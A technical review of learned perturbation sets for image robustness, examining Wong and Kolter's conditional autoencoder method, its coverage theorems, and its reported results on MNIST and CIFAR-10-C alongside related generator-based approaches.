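The tester can't use a grid for the moved digits, whose latent ball has 128 dimensions and a radius of 14. Covering the ball so that every latent vector is within 7 of a tested one would take at least 2¹²⁸ points, or about 3 × 10³⁸, because a ball of half the radius has 1/2¹²⁸ of the volume. Even that spacing would be much too coarse to give a useful bound.

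Many networks consist of ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. Once we fix which units are on and which are off, the network is a linear function plus a constant, and finding its closest output to x̃ is a routine calculation. An exact verifier can therefore work through the on-off patterns and discard whole groups of them when it can show that none of them gives a close enough output. This is difficult because there can be so many patterns. Wong and Kolter's simpler generator for noise has one hidden layer of 784 units, and that many ReLU units can have up to 2⁷⁸⁴ patterns, or about 10²³⁶.

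No efficient algorithm is likely to remove this difficulty for every network. Lei and colleagues proved that deciding whether a four-layer ReLU generator can produce a given output is NP-complete, and nobody knows an efficient algorithm for any NP-complete problem.

Duman Keles and Hegde (2023), in *On the Fine-Grained Hardness of Inverting Generative Models*, went further and estimated the time required. Their proof for exact outputs turns a logic puzzle into a network. Each latent number is 1 for "true" or −1 for "false". Each hidden unit represents one condition of the puzzle, such as "A or B or not C", and its weights make it output 0 if the condition holds and 1 if it doesn't. The last layer counts the broken conditions. The network can output 0 only if the puzzle has a solution, so a fast test of whether a network can produce a given output would also solve such puzzles quickly. If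 a well-known conjecture about these puzzles is true, the time needed grows roughly as 2ⁿ for n latent numbers.

Duman Keles and Hegde also studied approximate outputs, asking whether some z brings the output within δ of the target. This is the coverage question without a latent radius. For ℓ2 distance, which is the relevant one for mean squared error, the time again grows exponentially with n, under a weaker conjecture. They prove this for latent vectors of zeros and ones, and state without a written proof that it extends to real numbers. Adding a latent radius wouldn't avoid this growth, because the networks in their real-valued constructions begin by clipping each latent number to a short interval, so a large enough ball already contains every case that matters.

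These are worst-case results about networks designed to be hard to invert, and a trained decoder may be easier. Lei and colleagues show that inversion is fast, with high probability, if the weights are random and each layer is at least 2.1 times as wide as the one before. *When and How Can Deep Generative Models be Inverted?* (2020) gives an algorithm with guarantees for some networks with non-random weights, and reports that it works better than gradient descent in practice.

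The guarantees from Lei and colleagues don't help much with coverage. They apply to a picture that the generator produced, perhaps with a little noise added, but the tester is trying to find out whether the generator can produce something close to x̃. Wong and Kolter's simpler noise generator also has the wrong shape for them, because its latent vector, hidden layer and output all have 784 numbers.

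A smaller latent space would make lower bounds practical to compute, but the perturbation set may still be poor. *Learning Image Perturbations from Examples*, a 2021 Stanford student project by Sheng and Wu, adapted Wong and Kolter's code to digits rotated by up to 40 degrees. They cut the latent vector from 784 numbers to one, which came to control the angle. A grid search over one number takes almost no computation. At first, however, the digits became more blurred and distorted as the number increased. Sheng and Wu corrected this by adding a term to the training that tied the number more closely to the angle.

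### Results on the digits

Wong and Kolter trained two generators on noise and three on movement, and averaged each measure over the test digits. The movement generators differ in how many moved versions of each digit they were trained on.

| Generator | Latent radius | Encoder bound | PGD error | Expected approximation error | Over-approximation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, fully connected network | 28 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.65 |
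| Noise, convolutional network | 29 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Movement, unlimited versions | 14 | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.54 | 1.03 |
| Movement, one version per digit | 14 | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.61 | 1.34 |
| Movement, five versions per digit | 14 | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.86 |

For movement, the search lowers the error from 0.29 to 0.11, so a tester who relied on the encoder alone would have overstated the error by a factor of at least 2.5. The search reduces the error much less for noise.

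Wong and Kolter don't give the scale of the pixel values when they describe the digit experiments, but it is unlikely to be 0 to 1. On that scale, noise of at most 0.3 puts the perturbed digit within a mean squared error of 0.09 of the original, so using the original digit unchanged would give a much smaller error than the set's 0.25. The figures for movement are also too large for that scale. Two average digits that don't overlap in the 42 by 42 frame would have a mean squared error of only about 0.10, but random members of the set are on average 0.54 from the observed digit.

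The likely explanation is the common MNIST preparation step of dividing pixel values by their standard deviation, about 0.308, which multiplies every squared error by about 10.5. The paper does not document this step. It is an inference from the published numbers, which fit it well.

On the rescaled values, the error between an entirely black frame and a typical moved digit would be about 0.52. The closest member that PGD finds has about a fifth of that error, so the learned set captures much of the movement. The encoder's guess has more than half of the black frame's error. Random members do about as badly as the black frame, as expected, since a random movement usually puts the digit in a different place from the true one.

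The reconstruction error that Wong and Kolter report doesn't fit the other results. For the movement set with unlimited versions it is 0.04, well below both the encoder bound and the PGD error. They compute it by drawing a latent vector from the encoder's distribution and decoding it without any projection. The missing projection doesn't seem to explain the low error, because most of the sampled vectors should be inside the ball anyway. Their average squared distance from the centre is at most the number of latent dimensions plus twice the KL divergence of the encoder's distribution from the prior network's, provided that the encoder's distribution is no wider than the prior's. With the reported divergence of 22.2, this bound is 172, which corresponds to a distance of about 13, and the ball's radius is 14.

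If the reconstruction error is right, the set probably contains members much closer to the observed digits than those PGD found. It is also possible that the authors computed the measures under different conditions. The paper doesn't explain the difference. This doesn't weaken a claim of coverage, because an upper bound that is too high only makes the set look worse than it is.

The generator trained on one moved version of each digit has almost the same approximation error as the one trained on a new version every time. Wong and Kolter conclude that this perturbation doesn't take many samples to learn. But one version per digit still means 59,000 pairs, so the result is weak evidence about what happens when pairs are scarce. The set is also looser with one version per digit. Its random members are further from the observed digit on average (0.61 instead of 0.54), and so is the furthest member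 the search found (1.34 instead of 1.03). Measuring coverage alone would not reveal this. Five versions per digit were enough to remove the excess.

The results for noise are poor. If the noise is uniform between −0.3 and 0.3, the mean squared change is 0.3²/3 = 0.03, and dividing by 0.308² gives an unchanged-input error of about 0.32. The fully connected set lowers this to 0.25 and the convolutional set to 0.27, reductions of about 21% and 15%. Most of an MNIST picture is black, so if the program also clipped pixel values to the range from black to white, about half of the noise would disappear. The unchanged digit would then be closer to x̃ than anything PGD found in either set.

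The convolutional set is also narrow. Its closest known member has an error of 0.27, its random members average 0.32, and the furthest member found by the search has an error of 0.35. A set that contained little besides the clean digit would give similar errors. Wong and Kolter suspect that the convolutional network limits the set's size.

The size of the latent space does not explain the error, at least for the fully connected network. A generator with the same latent size could cover uniform noise almost perfectly, although training did not produce one. It would multiply each of its 784 latent numbers by 0.173, the standard deviation of the noise, and add the results to the 784 pixels. The latent vector for typical noise would then have a length of about √784 = 28, which is the radius that Wong and Kolter's rule selected.

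## Why training a conditional autoencoder limits the error

The encoder and the search measure one pair at a time. Wong and Kolter also proved that a well-trained CVAE can produce something close to the perturbed input, within a latent radius that one can calculate from the training loss. Locus Lab gives this as the reason for using a CVAE, and warns that the same may not hold for other generators such as generative adversarial networks (GANs). A GAN is trained to produce pictures that a second network can't distinguish from real ones. A convincing picture of fog can meet that goal without resembling the particular x̃ in a pair, whereas the CVAE's loss compares the output with x̃ directly.

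### The training objective

For each training pair, the encoder's estimate is a normal distribution q over latent vectors, with centre μ(x, x̃) and spread σ(x, x̃). The prior network's estimate is another normal distribution p, with centre μ(x) and spread σ(x). Training adjusts the networks to maximise

(average of log p(x̃ | z, x) over draws of z from q) − KL(q ‖ p).

The average is the reconstruction term. It is the log-density that the decoder assigns to the real x̃ when it works from the encoder's latent vectors. Wong and Kolter's decoder places a normal distribution with variance 1 around its output g(z, x), so for a picture with m pixel values

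log p(x̃ | z, x) = −½‖x̃ − g(z, x)‖² − ½ m log 2π.

Only the squared error depends on the networks, so a higher reconstruction term means a closer picture.

The KL divergence measures how much q differs from p, and is zero when they are the same. Without this penalty, the encoder could put the latent vectors for each pair anywhere, including far outside any ball around the prior's centre. The decoder could then reproduce every training picture perfectly even though the learned perturbation set contained none of them.

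Wong and Kolter multiply the KL by a weight during training. For the corrupted CIFAR-10 pictures, this weight rises from 0 to 0.01 over the first 400 of 1,000 passes through the data. Such a small weight leads to more accurate pictures but a larger KL. The theorem still applies because it depends only on the values that the two terms reach, not on how the networks were trained.

### Theorem 1

Suppose that for some pair (x, x̃) the reconstruction term is at least R, and the KL in the i-th latent dimension is at most ½Kᵢ. Let r be the radius of a ball that holds a share 1 − α of a standard normal distribution in k dimensions, where k is the length of the latent vector. Then there is a latent vector z with

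‖(z − μ(x)) / σ(x)‖₂ ≤ ε and ‖g(z, x) − x̃‖₂² ≤ δ,

where

ε = Br + √(ΣKᵢ) and δ = −(2R + m log 2π) / (1 − α).

B grows with the largest Kᵢ and equals 1 when every Kᵢ is zero. If R is the exact value of the reconstruction term, then the average squared error of the decoder's pictures is A = −(2R + m log 2π), and δ = A/(1 − α). For α = 0.05, δ is about 5% more than A.

The paper's main text bounds the total KL by ½ΣKᵢ, but the appendix bounds it by ΣKᵢ because its proof omits the factor of ½ in the formula for the KL between two normal distributions. The main text is correct, so Kᵢ has to be twice the KL in dimension i.

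### The proof

Measuring latent vectors from the prior's centre, in units of the prior's standard deviation, makes the prior a standard normal distribution. Zheng, He and colleagues (2023) show in *Learning Manifold Dimensions with Conditional Variational Autoencoders* that a CVAE of this kind can always be rewritten with such a prior without changing its loss. In dimension i, let dᵢ be the distance between the encoder's centre and the prior's in these units, and let sᵢ be the encoder's variance divided by the prior's.

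1. **Some point near the encoder's centre gives a small error.** A draw from the encoder is its centre plus its spread times v, where v is a standard normal vector. Suppose that every v of length at most r gave a squared error above A/(1 − α). Those vectors make up a share 1 − α of all draws, so they alone would contribute more than A to the average. The remaining draws can't bring the average back down, because squared errors are never negative. But the average is A, so at least one v of length at most r must give an error of A/(1 − α) or less.

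2. **The KL limits how far the encoder's distribution is from the prior's.** The KL in dimension i is ½(sᵢ + dᵢ² − 1 − log sᵢ), and this is at most ½Kᵢ. Since sᵢ − log sᵢ is never below 1, it follows that dᵢ² ≤ Kᵢ. Since dᵢ² is never negative, it also follows that sᵢ − log sᵢ ≤ 1 + Kᵢ. The left-hand side is lowest at sᵢ = 1 and rises in both directions, so sᵢ must lie between two values aᵢ and bᵢ on either side of 1. Wong and Kolter write these values with the Lambert W function, the inverse of w·eʷ. B is the square root of the largest bᵢ.

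3. **The triangle inequality joins the two.** To get from the prior's centre to the good point, go first to the encoder's centre and then along the scaled v. The first part has length at most √(ΣKᵢ). The second has length at most Br, because scaling by the encoder's relative spread stretches v by a factor of at most B. The total is at most ε.

A generator with one latent dimension shows how loose these steps are. Suppose the encoder's centre is 1 and its spread is 0.5. The KL is then 0.818, so K is 1.636. For α = 0.05 in one dimension, r is 1.96. The good point is therefore at most 1 + 0.5 × 1.96 = 1.98 from the prior's centre, but the theorem gives ε = 5.21. Most of the excess comes from B, which is 2.01 although the encoder's relative spread is only 0.5. B is this large because a wide encoder can have the same KL as a narrow one, and the bound must hold for both.

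### The radius for corrupted photographs

Wong and Kolter report an average KL of 69.3 on the CIFAR-10 test pairs. To see what the theorem gives, we treat this average as the KL of a single typical pair. The latent dimension is 512 in the encoder table and 500 in the decoder table. We use 512, set α = 0.05, and spread the KL evenly over the dimensions.

Each Kᵢ is then 2 × 69.3/512, or 0.27, which lets the encoder's variance be anything from 0.43 to 1.93 times the prior's. B is the square root of 1.93, or 1.39. The ball that holds 95% of a 512-dimensional normal distribution has a radius r of 23.8. So

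ε = 1.39 × 23.8 + √138.6 ≈ 44.8.

With 500 latent numbers the result is 44.5. Taking Kᵢ as the KL itself, as the appendix wrongly does, would give 38.5. Wong and Kolter's perturbation set has a radius of 28, so with any of these values the theorem guarantees a good point only in a much larger set than the one they used.

Their digit sets have the same problem.

| Learned set | Latent numbers | Average KL | Theorem's ε | Radius used |
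|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moved digits | 128 | 22.2 | 24.6 | 14 |
| Noisy digits, fully connected network | 784 | 585.5 | 91.4 | 28 |
| Corrupted photographs | 512 | 69.3 | 44.8 | 28 |

Assuming that the KL is spread evenly across all 512 dimensions gives the smallest ε, because B depends on the largest Kᵢ. If only 50 dimensions share the same total KL for the corrupted photographs, ε rises to 67. If ten share it, ε is 112, and if it is all in one dimension, ε is 298.

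An uneven spread is also more likely. Zheng and colleagues studied CVAEs that reach the best possible loss as the decoder's variance shrinks towards zero. They proved that such a CVAE uses only as many latent dimensions as x̃ has ways of varying once x is known. The moved digits vary in four ways, so an ideal CVAE would put nearly all its KL in four of the 128 dimensions, which would raise ε for this set from 24.6 to about 55. Real training may not reach this ideal. Wong and Kolter also keep the decoder's variance fixed, although a KL weight of 0.01 has much the same effect as a variance of 0.01.

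The tester can choose α to make r smaller, but for the corrupted photographs, lowering ε to 28 this way makes δ too large to be useful. It requires an r of 11.7. Nearly all draws from a 512-dimensional normal distribution have a length between 20 and 25, so a ball of radius 11.7 holds less than 10⁻⁶⁰ of the probability, and computing δ means dividing A by that probability.

### A tighter argument for the same set

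A set can still be good even if the theorem doesn't cover it. The looseness in B suggests that it would be better to ask how many of the encoder's draws fall inside the ball of radius 28 than to bound how far away a good point could be. The paper does not make this argument.

The average squared distance of a draw from the prior's centre is Σ(sᵢ + dᵢ²). By the KL formula, this equals k plus twice the KL plus Σ log sᵢ. If the encoder is no wider than the prior in any dimension, every log sᵢ is zero or negative, so the average is at most 512 + 138.6 = 650.6. This corresponds to a distance of 25.5, which is inside the ball. The variance of the squared distance is at most 2 × 512 + 4 × 138.6, or about 1,578. Cantelli's inequality limits how often a quantity can exceed its average by a given amount, and it implies that at least 91% of the draws are within 28 of the centre.

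Step 1 of the proof applies to any region that holds a known share of the draws, so the set Wong and Kolter used would contain a member whose squared error is at most A/0.91, about 10% above the average.

This depends on the encoder being no wider than the prior. Zheng and colleagues' result makes that plausible, since the encoder in their ideal CVAE becomes very narrow in the dimensions it uses and nothing would make it wider than the prior in the others. Wong and Kolter don't report the variances, but anyone with the trained networks can compute them. An even simpler check is to draw latent vectors from the encoder, discard those outside the ball, decode the rest and keep the closest picture. That picture's error is an upper bound on the approximation error, like the encoder bound, but it doesn't rely on a theorem.

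It would be worth doing here. The average reconstruction error is 0.00057 per pixel value, so the argument predicts members at a distance of about 0.0006, but the encoder and the search found none closer than about 0.005 on average. The moved digits showed a similar mismatch.

### Averages, and pairs outside the training data

The numbers above are based on averages over the test set, but the theorem applies to the R and Kᵢ of an individual pair. Some pairs could have a KL in the hundreds even though the average is 69.3.

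The averages still limit how many pairs can have a large error or KL. At most 10% of the pairs can have a reconstruction error of ten times the average or higher, and the same holds for the KL. At least 80% of the pairs therefore stay below both limits, with an error under 0.0057 and a KL under 693. If each pair's KL is evenly spread, then by the theorem each of these pairs has a member within a mean squared error of 0.006 in a set of radius 92. That error is well below the unchanged-input error of roughly 0.02 for these corruptions, but the radius is more than three times the one Wong and Kolter chose.

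The remaining pairs could all have the same corruption. If twelve corruptions appear equally often, each makes up about 8% of the pairs, so a perturbation set could miss one entirely without breaking these limits. To check how well the set covers frost, a tester has to average the error over the frosted pictures alone.

Training raises the objective on the training pairs, but a flexible network can still do badly on other pairs. The theorem also holds for a new pair, but only with the values of R and Kᵢ that the networks reach on that pair, and computing those values requires x̃. Wong and Kolter avoid this problem by reporting every measure on test pictures.

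Some results in statistical theory limit a model's error on unseen data. *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Multivariate Linear Regression and Linear Autoencoders* (2025) defines the generalisation gap as the difference between a model's true risk and its risk on the training data. A PAC ("probably approximately correct") bound is a limit that this gap stays below with high probability. PAC-Bayes bounds limit the gap averaged over a distribution of models, and are usually much tighter. *Variational excess risk bound for general state space models* (2023) credits Mbacke and colleagues with a PAC-Bayes bound on the reconstruction loss of variational autoencoders under the true data distribution. Such a bound could supply the value of A that Theorem 1 needs, again as an average over pairs.

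The failure rate can be estimated more directly with a separate set of test pairs. If a tester checks one randomly chosen pair from each of 10,000 test photographs, the share that fails is within about one percentage point of the true rate, with 95% confidence. This estimate, too, applies only to new pairs of the same kind.

### What happens elsewhere in the ball

Theorem 1 guarantees one good member and places no limit on the others, as Wong and Kolter's narrow spike shows.

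If the squared error is a spike of height a and width 2/a², its average is at most 0.4 × a × 2/a², or 0.8/a, because the standard normal density is never above 0.4. For a = 1,000, the average is below 0.001 while the worst squared error is 1,000. Fewer than one random draw in a million lands on the spike, so sampling would almost certainly miss it. A gradient search would probably also miss it, because the gradient is zero everywhere else.

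A real decoder can't have arbitrarily sharp spikes. If the spike is a triangle, its sides have slope a³, so a known Lipschitz constant L for the decoder limits the spike's height. More generally, any two latent vectors in the ball are at most 2ε apart, so any two members of the set are at most 2Lε apart. Zheng and colleagues assume a Lipschitz decoder in their proofs, but Wong and Kolter do not in their theorem. A ReLU network always has a finite L, but the CVAE objective does nothing to keep it small, and for a deep network the bound can be too large to be useful.

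In a high-dimensional latent space, the region that training neglects can be wide. If the encoder's distribution is about as wide as the prior in most of the 512 dimensions, nearly all its draws land on a thin shell more than 20 units from its centre. During training, the decoder therefore almost never receives a latent vector near that centre, so the objective barely constrains the pictures it produces there. The encoder bound decodes the encoder's central guess, which is this centre. A decoder that ignores most of the dimensions will treat the centre much like the shell. The ideal CVAE of Zheng and colleagues does this, but Theorem 1 does not guarantee that a decoder will.

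### Theorem 2 and random members

The second theorem concerns the expected approximation error. Here the draws come from the prior, cut off at radius r, and no longer from the encoder. Wong and Kolter prove that

expected squared error ≤ H × A/(1 − α),

where H depends exponentially on the Kᵢ and on r.

The proof rewrites the average over the prior as an average over the encoder's draws, weighting each draw by the ratio of the prior's density to the encoder's density at that point. If this ratio is at most H everywhere, the average over the prior is at most H times the average over the encoder's draws, apart from the factor 1/(1 − α) that the cut-off introduces. The cut-off is needed because the ratio of two normal densities can grow without limit in the tails.

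Even inside the cut-off, the ratio of the prior's density to the encoder's can be very large. In the example with one latent number, the encoder has centre 1 and spread 0.5, so the point −1.96 is almost six spreads from the centre. The prior produces values near −1.96 fairly often and the encoder almost never does, so the ratio there is about three million. A small error on the encoder's draws therefore gives almost no information about the pictures that the decoder makes from values near −1.96.

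The factor gets much larger with more dimensions. The proof bounds the ratio one dimension at a time, so it replaces the ball with a box in which every latent number can be as large as r at once, and multiplies the 512 separate bounds. For the corrupted photographs, with the KL spread evenly and r = 23.8, this method needs an H above 10⁸⁰⁰⁰⁰. Two pictures with values between 0 and 1 can't have a mean squared error above 1, so Theorem 2 gives no usable limit for this set. The measured expected error is only about 50 times the reconstruction error.

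Wong and Kolter argue that some gap between the two theorems is desirable. In a perturbation set that covers twelve corruptions, for example, a random member will usually show a different corruption from x̃.

For the same reason, even with a perfect encoder, training on these pictures can't reach the limit in which the Kᵢ go to zero, ε falls to r and δ vanishes. If every Kᵢ is zero, the encoder's distribution is the same for all twelve corruptions, so the latent vector doesn't indicate which one the decoder should produce. To reproduce all twelve exactly, the latent vector has to identify the corruption, which takes an average KL of at least log 12, or about 2.5. Wong and Kolter also note that CVAEs don't reach this limit in practice, but they attribute this to the imperfect fit of the encoder's distribution.

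## Common corruptions of small photographs

Wong and Kolter next trained a generator on perturbations for which they had examples but no formula. They used twelve of the fifteen corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, all at the highest severity. These were four blurs (defocus, glass, motion and zoom), three kinds of weather (snow, frost and fog) and five digital changes (brightness, contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression). They left out the three kinds of noise because norm balls already describe similar perturbations. Applying the twelve corruptions to each of the 50,000 training photographs gave 600,000 pairs of original and corrupted images, and they set aside 2% of the pairs for validation.

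The validation pairs gave a latent radius of 28, far below the roughly 45 that the theorem would require. The radius also covered new pictures. Among the 120,000 test pairs, the most distant encoding was 26.6 from the centre, so the encoder bound never needed the projection step.

### Which picture the generator starts from

A corrupted photograph can be paired with its clean original or with another corrupted version of the same scene. Wong and Kolter compared three ways of choosing the pairs.

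| Pairs | Latent radius | Encoder bound | PGD error | Expected approximation error | Average KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean to corrupted | 28 | 0.005 | 0.006 | 0.029 | 69 |
| Any version to any other | 34 | 0.019 | 0.010 | 0.035 | 161 |
| Corrupted to corrupted | 28 | 0.019 | 0.007 | 0.038 | 183 |

If the generator starts from a clean photograph, it only has to add a corruption. If it starts from a pixelated one, it may have to undo the pixelation to produce a frosted version, and the latent vector has to supply the fine detail that the pixelated picture lacks. The KL column fits this explanation, since the KL rises when the latent vector has to carry more information about x̃. Wong and Kolter recommend starting from the clean picture whenever there is one. They suggest that the mixed pairs need a larger radius because the generator must also produce clean pictures.

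They also describe the clean-to-corrupted set as substantially better on every measure, which is too strong. The two sets have the same radius and the same over-approximation error, 0.17. The clean-to-corrupted set's encoder bound is almost four times lower, but much of this apparent difference comes from the encoder's guesses, since the search reduces the corrupted-to-corrupted set's error from 0.019 to 0.007.

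In the first row of the table, PGD oddly raises the average error, from 0.005 at the encoder's guess to 0.006. Both values are upper bounds, so the lower one is the better estimate, and Wong and Kolter use it in their main text.

Rounding alone can't explain this. If the search had never ended with a higher error than it started with, its average error would be no higher than the encoder's, and rounding both to three decimals would not reverse their order. But rounding can make a tiny increase look large, because 0.00549 becomes 0.005 and 0.00551 becomes 0.006.

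The step size is a more likely cause. Each step is a twentieth of the radius, or 1.4, while half of all encodings are within 3.9 of the centre. If the encoder's guess is already close to a minimum, steps this long can overshoot it repeatedly and end at a higher error. For the other two kinds of pairs, the encoder's guesses were poor enough that the same search improved them. Keeping the lowest error found for each pair would remove the anomaly, and shorter steps would probably bring the estimate below 0.005.

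### How latent distance sorts the corruptions

A latent radius of 5 includes defocus blur, JPEG compression and motion blur but excludes fog, frost, snow, elastic distortion and glass blur. The size of the pixel change does not explain this difference, since Kireev and colleagues measured almost the same average ℓ2 distance for motion blur and elastic distortion at this severity.

The amount of randomness in each corruption may explain the order better. Placing an encoding at distance d from the centre adds ½d² nats to the KL, which is 12.5 nats at a distance of 5. Training therefore keeps encodings close to the centre unless the decoder needs the extra information. At a fixed severity, defocus blur and JPEG compression do the same thing every time, and motion blur adds only a random direction. The five omitted corruptions all involve a random pattern, such as the shape of the fog, the position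 of the frost or the way glass blur shuffles neighbouring pixels. To reproduce a particular x̃, the latent vector has to describe that pattern. Wong and Kolter do not discuss why the corruptions fall in this order, so this explanation is a guess.

They also don't place brightness, contrast, pixelation and zoom blur in either group, but most of these pictures must have encodings within 5 of the centre. The median distance over all encodings is 3.9, so at least half of them are inside that radius. The three corruptions that are fully inside account for a quarter of the pairs, and the five omitted ones contribute almost nothing to that half. The remaining four make up a third of the pairs and must supply at least another quarter of all encodings, so at least three-quarters of their own encodings are inside the radius.

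The encodings are much further out when the pairs contain no clean originals. The median distance for these corrupted-to-corrupted pairs is 10.8, so a radius of 5 would exclude most of them. The same latent radius therefore doesn't mean the same thing for different generators, even when they are trained on the same twelve corruptions.

### What an average error of 0.005 can hide

The average of 0.005 covers all twelve corruptions at the full radius of 28. To judge it, we need the unchanged-input error for each corruption. We can approximate this error for ten of the twelve by squaring the average ℓ2 distances from Kireev and colleagues and dividing by 3,072. These estimates are slightly too low, as was the earlier one for the ℓ2 ball.

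| Corruption | Approximate unchanged-input error | Encodings within latent radius 5 |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 0.002 | All |
| Defocus blur | 0.003 | All |
| Pixelation | 0.003 | Not stated |
| Elastic distortion | 0.007 | Left out |
| Motion blur | 0.008 | All |
| Contrast | 0.029 | Not stated |
| Fog | 0.034 | Left out |
| Frost | 0.034 | Left out |
| Snow | 0.048 | Left out |
| Brightness | 0.055 | Not stated |

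For JPEG compression, defocus blur and pixelation, the clean photograph is within about 0.003 of the corrupted one. A learned set with an error of 0.005 on these three would do worse than a set containing only the clean photograph. The 0.005 tolerance is much stricter for snow or brightness, where it is about a tenth of the error from leaving the photograph unchanged.

The average is also consistent with a complete failure on frost. An average error of 0.005 over twelve equally common corruptions means that their errors add up to 0.060. If the closest member to a frosted picture were no closer to it than the clean original, frost would contribute 0.034, and the published average would still hold if the other eleven had errors of about 0.0023 each. Fog and frost could not both fail this badly, because their errors alone would add up to 0.068.

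Nothing suggests that the set misses frost. Wong and Kolter's random samples and interpolations include a range of plausible corruptions. But they publish only the average error across all corruptions, although their test set has 10,000 pairs for each one. Reporting the error for each of the twelve corruptions, alongside the corresponding error for the unchanged input, would settle whether the set misses frost.

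### Whether coverage pays

Wong and Kolter trained image classifiers in several ways and tested them on clean photographs, on the twelve corruptions, and on three corruptions not used in training (Gaussian blur, spatter and increased colour saturation). They also attacked each classifier with a 50-step search for the worst member of the learned set, at latent radii containing 25%, 50% and 75% of the encodings. All results are percentages of correct answers.

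| Training | Clean | Twelve corruptions | Three unseen corruptions | Attack, radius 2.7 | Attack, radius 3.9 | Attack, radius 10.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.2 | 67.0 | 68.1 | 20.1 | 17.8 | 10.1 |
| AugMix | 92.0 | 68.8 | 82.9 | 39.5 | 34.4 | 16.8 |
| ℓ∞ ball | 89.7 | 71.2 | 80.3 | 60.2 | 50.7 | 23.6 |
| ℓ2 ball | 90.8 | 74.4 | 82.8 | 58.4 | 48.1 | 20.6 |
| Corrupted pictures themselves | 90.6 | 87.7 | 85.0 | 42.4 | 37.2 | 17.8 |
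| Random members of the learned set | 94.5 | 90.5 | 89.6 | 68.6 | 63.3 | 43.4 |
| Worst members of the learned set | 94.6 | 90.3 | 89.9 | 72.1 | 66.1 | 55.6 |

(The paper's text gives 17.8% for training on the corrupted pictures at radius 3.9. Its table has 37.2% there and 17.8% at radius 10.2.)

Training on the learned set raises accuracy on the twelve corruptions from 67.0% to just over 90%. Training directly on the corrupted pictures, without the generator, reaches 87.7%, so the generator accounts for only 2.6 to 2.8 points of the gain.

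The learned set's extra points must come from members other than the training corruptions, such as milder corruptions and pictures between two corruptions. They can't come from better coverage of the training corruptions, because the twelve corrupted versions of a training photograph already form a perturbation set with zero approximation error for every observed pair, which the learned set can at best match. Wong and Kolter's direct training used only the highest severity, so it may have provided few or no mildly altered pictures. That would also help to explain why it lowered accuracy on clean photographs by 4.6 points, while training on the learned set lowered it by less than one. Wong and Kolter tuned the learning rate for direct training and reused it for the other methods, so the training schedule did not favour the learned set.

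Training on the worst members of the learned set gives slightly lower accuracy on ordinary corruptions than training on random members. Under attack, it raises accuracy at radius 10.2 from 43.4% to 55.6%. But the attack searches the same set that the classifier trained on, so this gain shows that training worked on that set, not that the set contains real corruptions. Half of the encodings, including those of fog, frost and snow, lie beyond radius 3.9, so the 66.1% at that radius is not evidence of robustness to bad weather.

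Wong and Kolter caution against reading much into the other rows. The norm-ball and AugMix classifiers were not trained on corrupted images and were designed for other kinds of robustness. Wong and Kolter used published norm-ball models without adjusting the radius for corruptions, and Kireev and colleagues later found that this adjustment matters a great deal. They also retrained AugMix with its official code and got worse results than its designers had published, as other users of the code had also reported.

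On the three unseen corruptions, training on the worst members gives 89.9% accuracy, compared with 68.1% for standard training. Wong and Kolter report only accuracy on these corruptions, which does not establish that the learned set covers them. The set may well contain close matches to Gaussian blur, which looks much like defocus blur, but spatter does not clearly resemble any of the twelve. Training on an ℓ2 ball, which uses no corrupted pictures, also reaches 82.8% on these three corruptions, so much of the improvement may have nothing to do with coverage. The encoder bound would be easy to compute for these pairs.

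Other evidence does link coverage to accuracy. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, built 512 training schemes from every combination of nine simple image edits. They represented each edit or corruption by its average effect on a neural network's responses to 100 photographs. For each scheme, they then measured the distance from a corruption to the closest of 100,000 sampled edits. This "minimal sample distance" resembles the approximation error, but compares kinds of alteration instead of individual pictures.

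Schemes that came closer to a corruption generally had lower error on it. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings agree perfectly, was above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C. Brightness was an exception, possibly because the network's responses represent it poorly. In one experiment, overlaying shifted copies of a picture, which resembles motion blur, helped classifiers with that corruption, but changing its colours did not.

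Mintun and colleagues also tested whether the closest sample matters more than the average one. They trained on mixtures of impulse noise and motion blur, then tested on impulse noise. As the share of impulse noise in training fell, the average training picture moved steadily away from impulse noise, but error stayed low until that share was almost zero. So for training, it can be enough for a perturbation set to contain a corruption, even if random draws seldom produce it. This supports measuring the approximation error separately from the expected approximation error.

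They then chose new corruptions that were, by their measure, far from those in the standard benchmark. The training schemes designed for robustness did significantly worse on these. High accuracy on unseen corruptions may therefore depend on how similar they are to the alterations used in training. But the tiny norm balls of Kireev and colleagues also improve accuracy on corruptions far outside them, so coverage is not the whole explanation.

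### Generators trained without pairs

The generators in *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, Hassani and Pappas, 2020) learn from two unpaired collections, such as road signs in sunshine and other road signs in snow. Training makes the altered sunny pictures, as a group, resemble the snowy ones. Most of the generators use MUNIT, an image-translation system that combines autoencoders with GANs. Robey and colleagues chose a range of −1 to 1 for each latent number, whereas Wong and Kolter computed their radius from validation pairs.

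Matching two collections is not enough for coverage. Suppose one picture is uniformly grey at 0.2 and another at 0.4, and brighter light raises them to 0.6 and 0.8. A generator that turns the first into 0.8 and the second into 0.6 reproduces the bright collection exactly, but each output has a mean squared error of 0.04 from the correct picture. MUNIT is designed to separate a picture's content from its lighting or weather, which makes large mismatches less likely but doesn't guarantee the right change for each picture.

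Robey and colleagues judged a generator by the accuracy of the classifiers it helped to train. They saved a generator at eight points between 10 and 4,000 training steps, while it learned to raise the contrast of photographed house numbers, and trained classifiers with each saved version. After 10 steps the generator produced only noise, and the classifier did about as well as one with standard training. Classifiers trained with later versions were more accurate on real high-contrast pictures. In the main comparison on this task, accuracy rose from 55.9% with standard training to 74.3% with training that used a generator.

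That is good evidence that the generator is useful, but it doesn't measure coverage. Robey and colleagues acknowledge that a learned generator is not guaranteed to reflect natural conditions accurately. They could have tested some of their generators directly, because their experiments included snow, fog and other corruptions from ImageNet-C, where a program makes each corrupted picture from a known original.

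In *Achieving Robustness in the Wild via Adversarial Mixing with Disentangled Representations*, Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2019) perturb photographs using StyleGAN, a generator of realistic pictures such as faces. StyleGAN's coarse latent variables control features such as pose, and its fine ones mainly control colour. They keep a photograph's coarse variables and replace its fine ones, on the assumption that the fine ones never affect the correct label.

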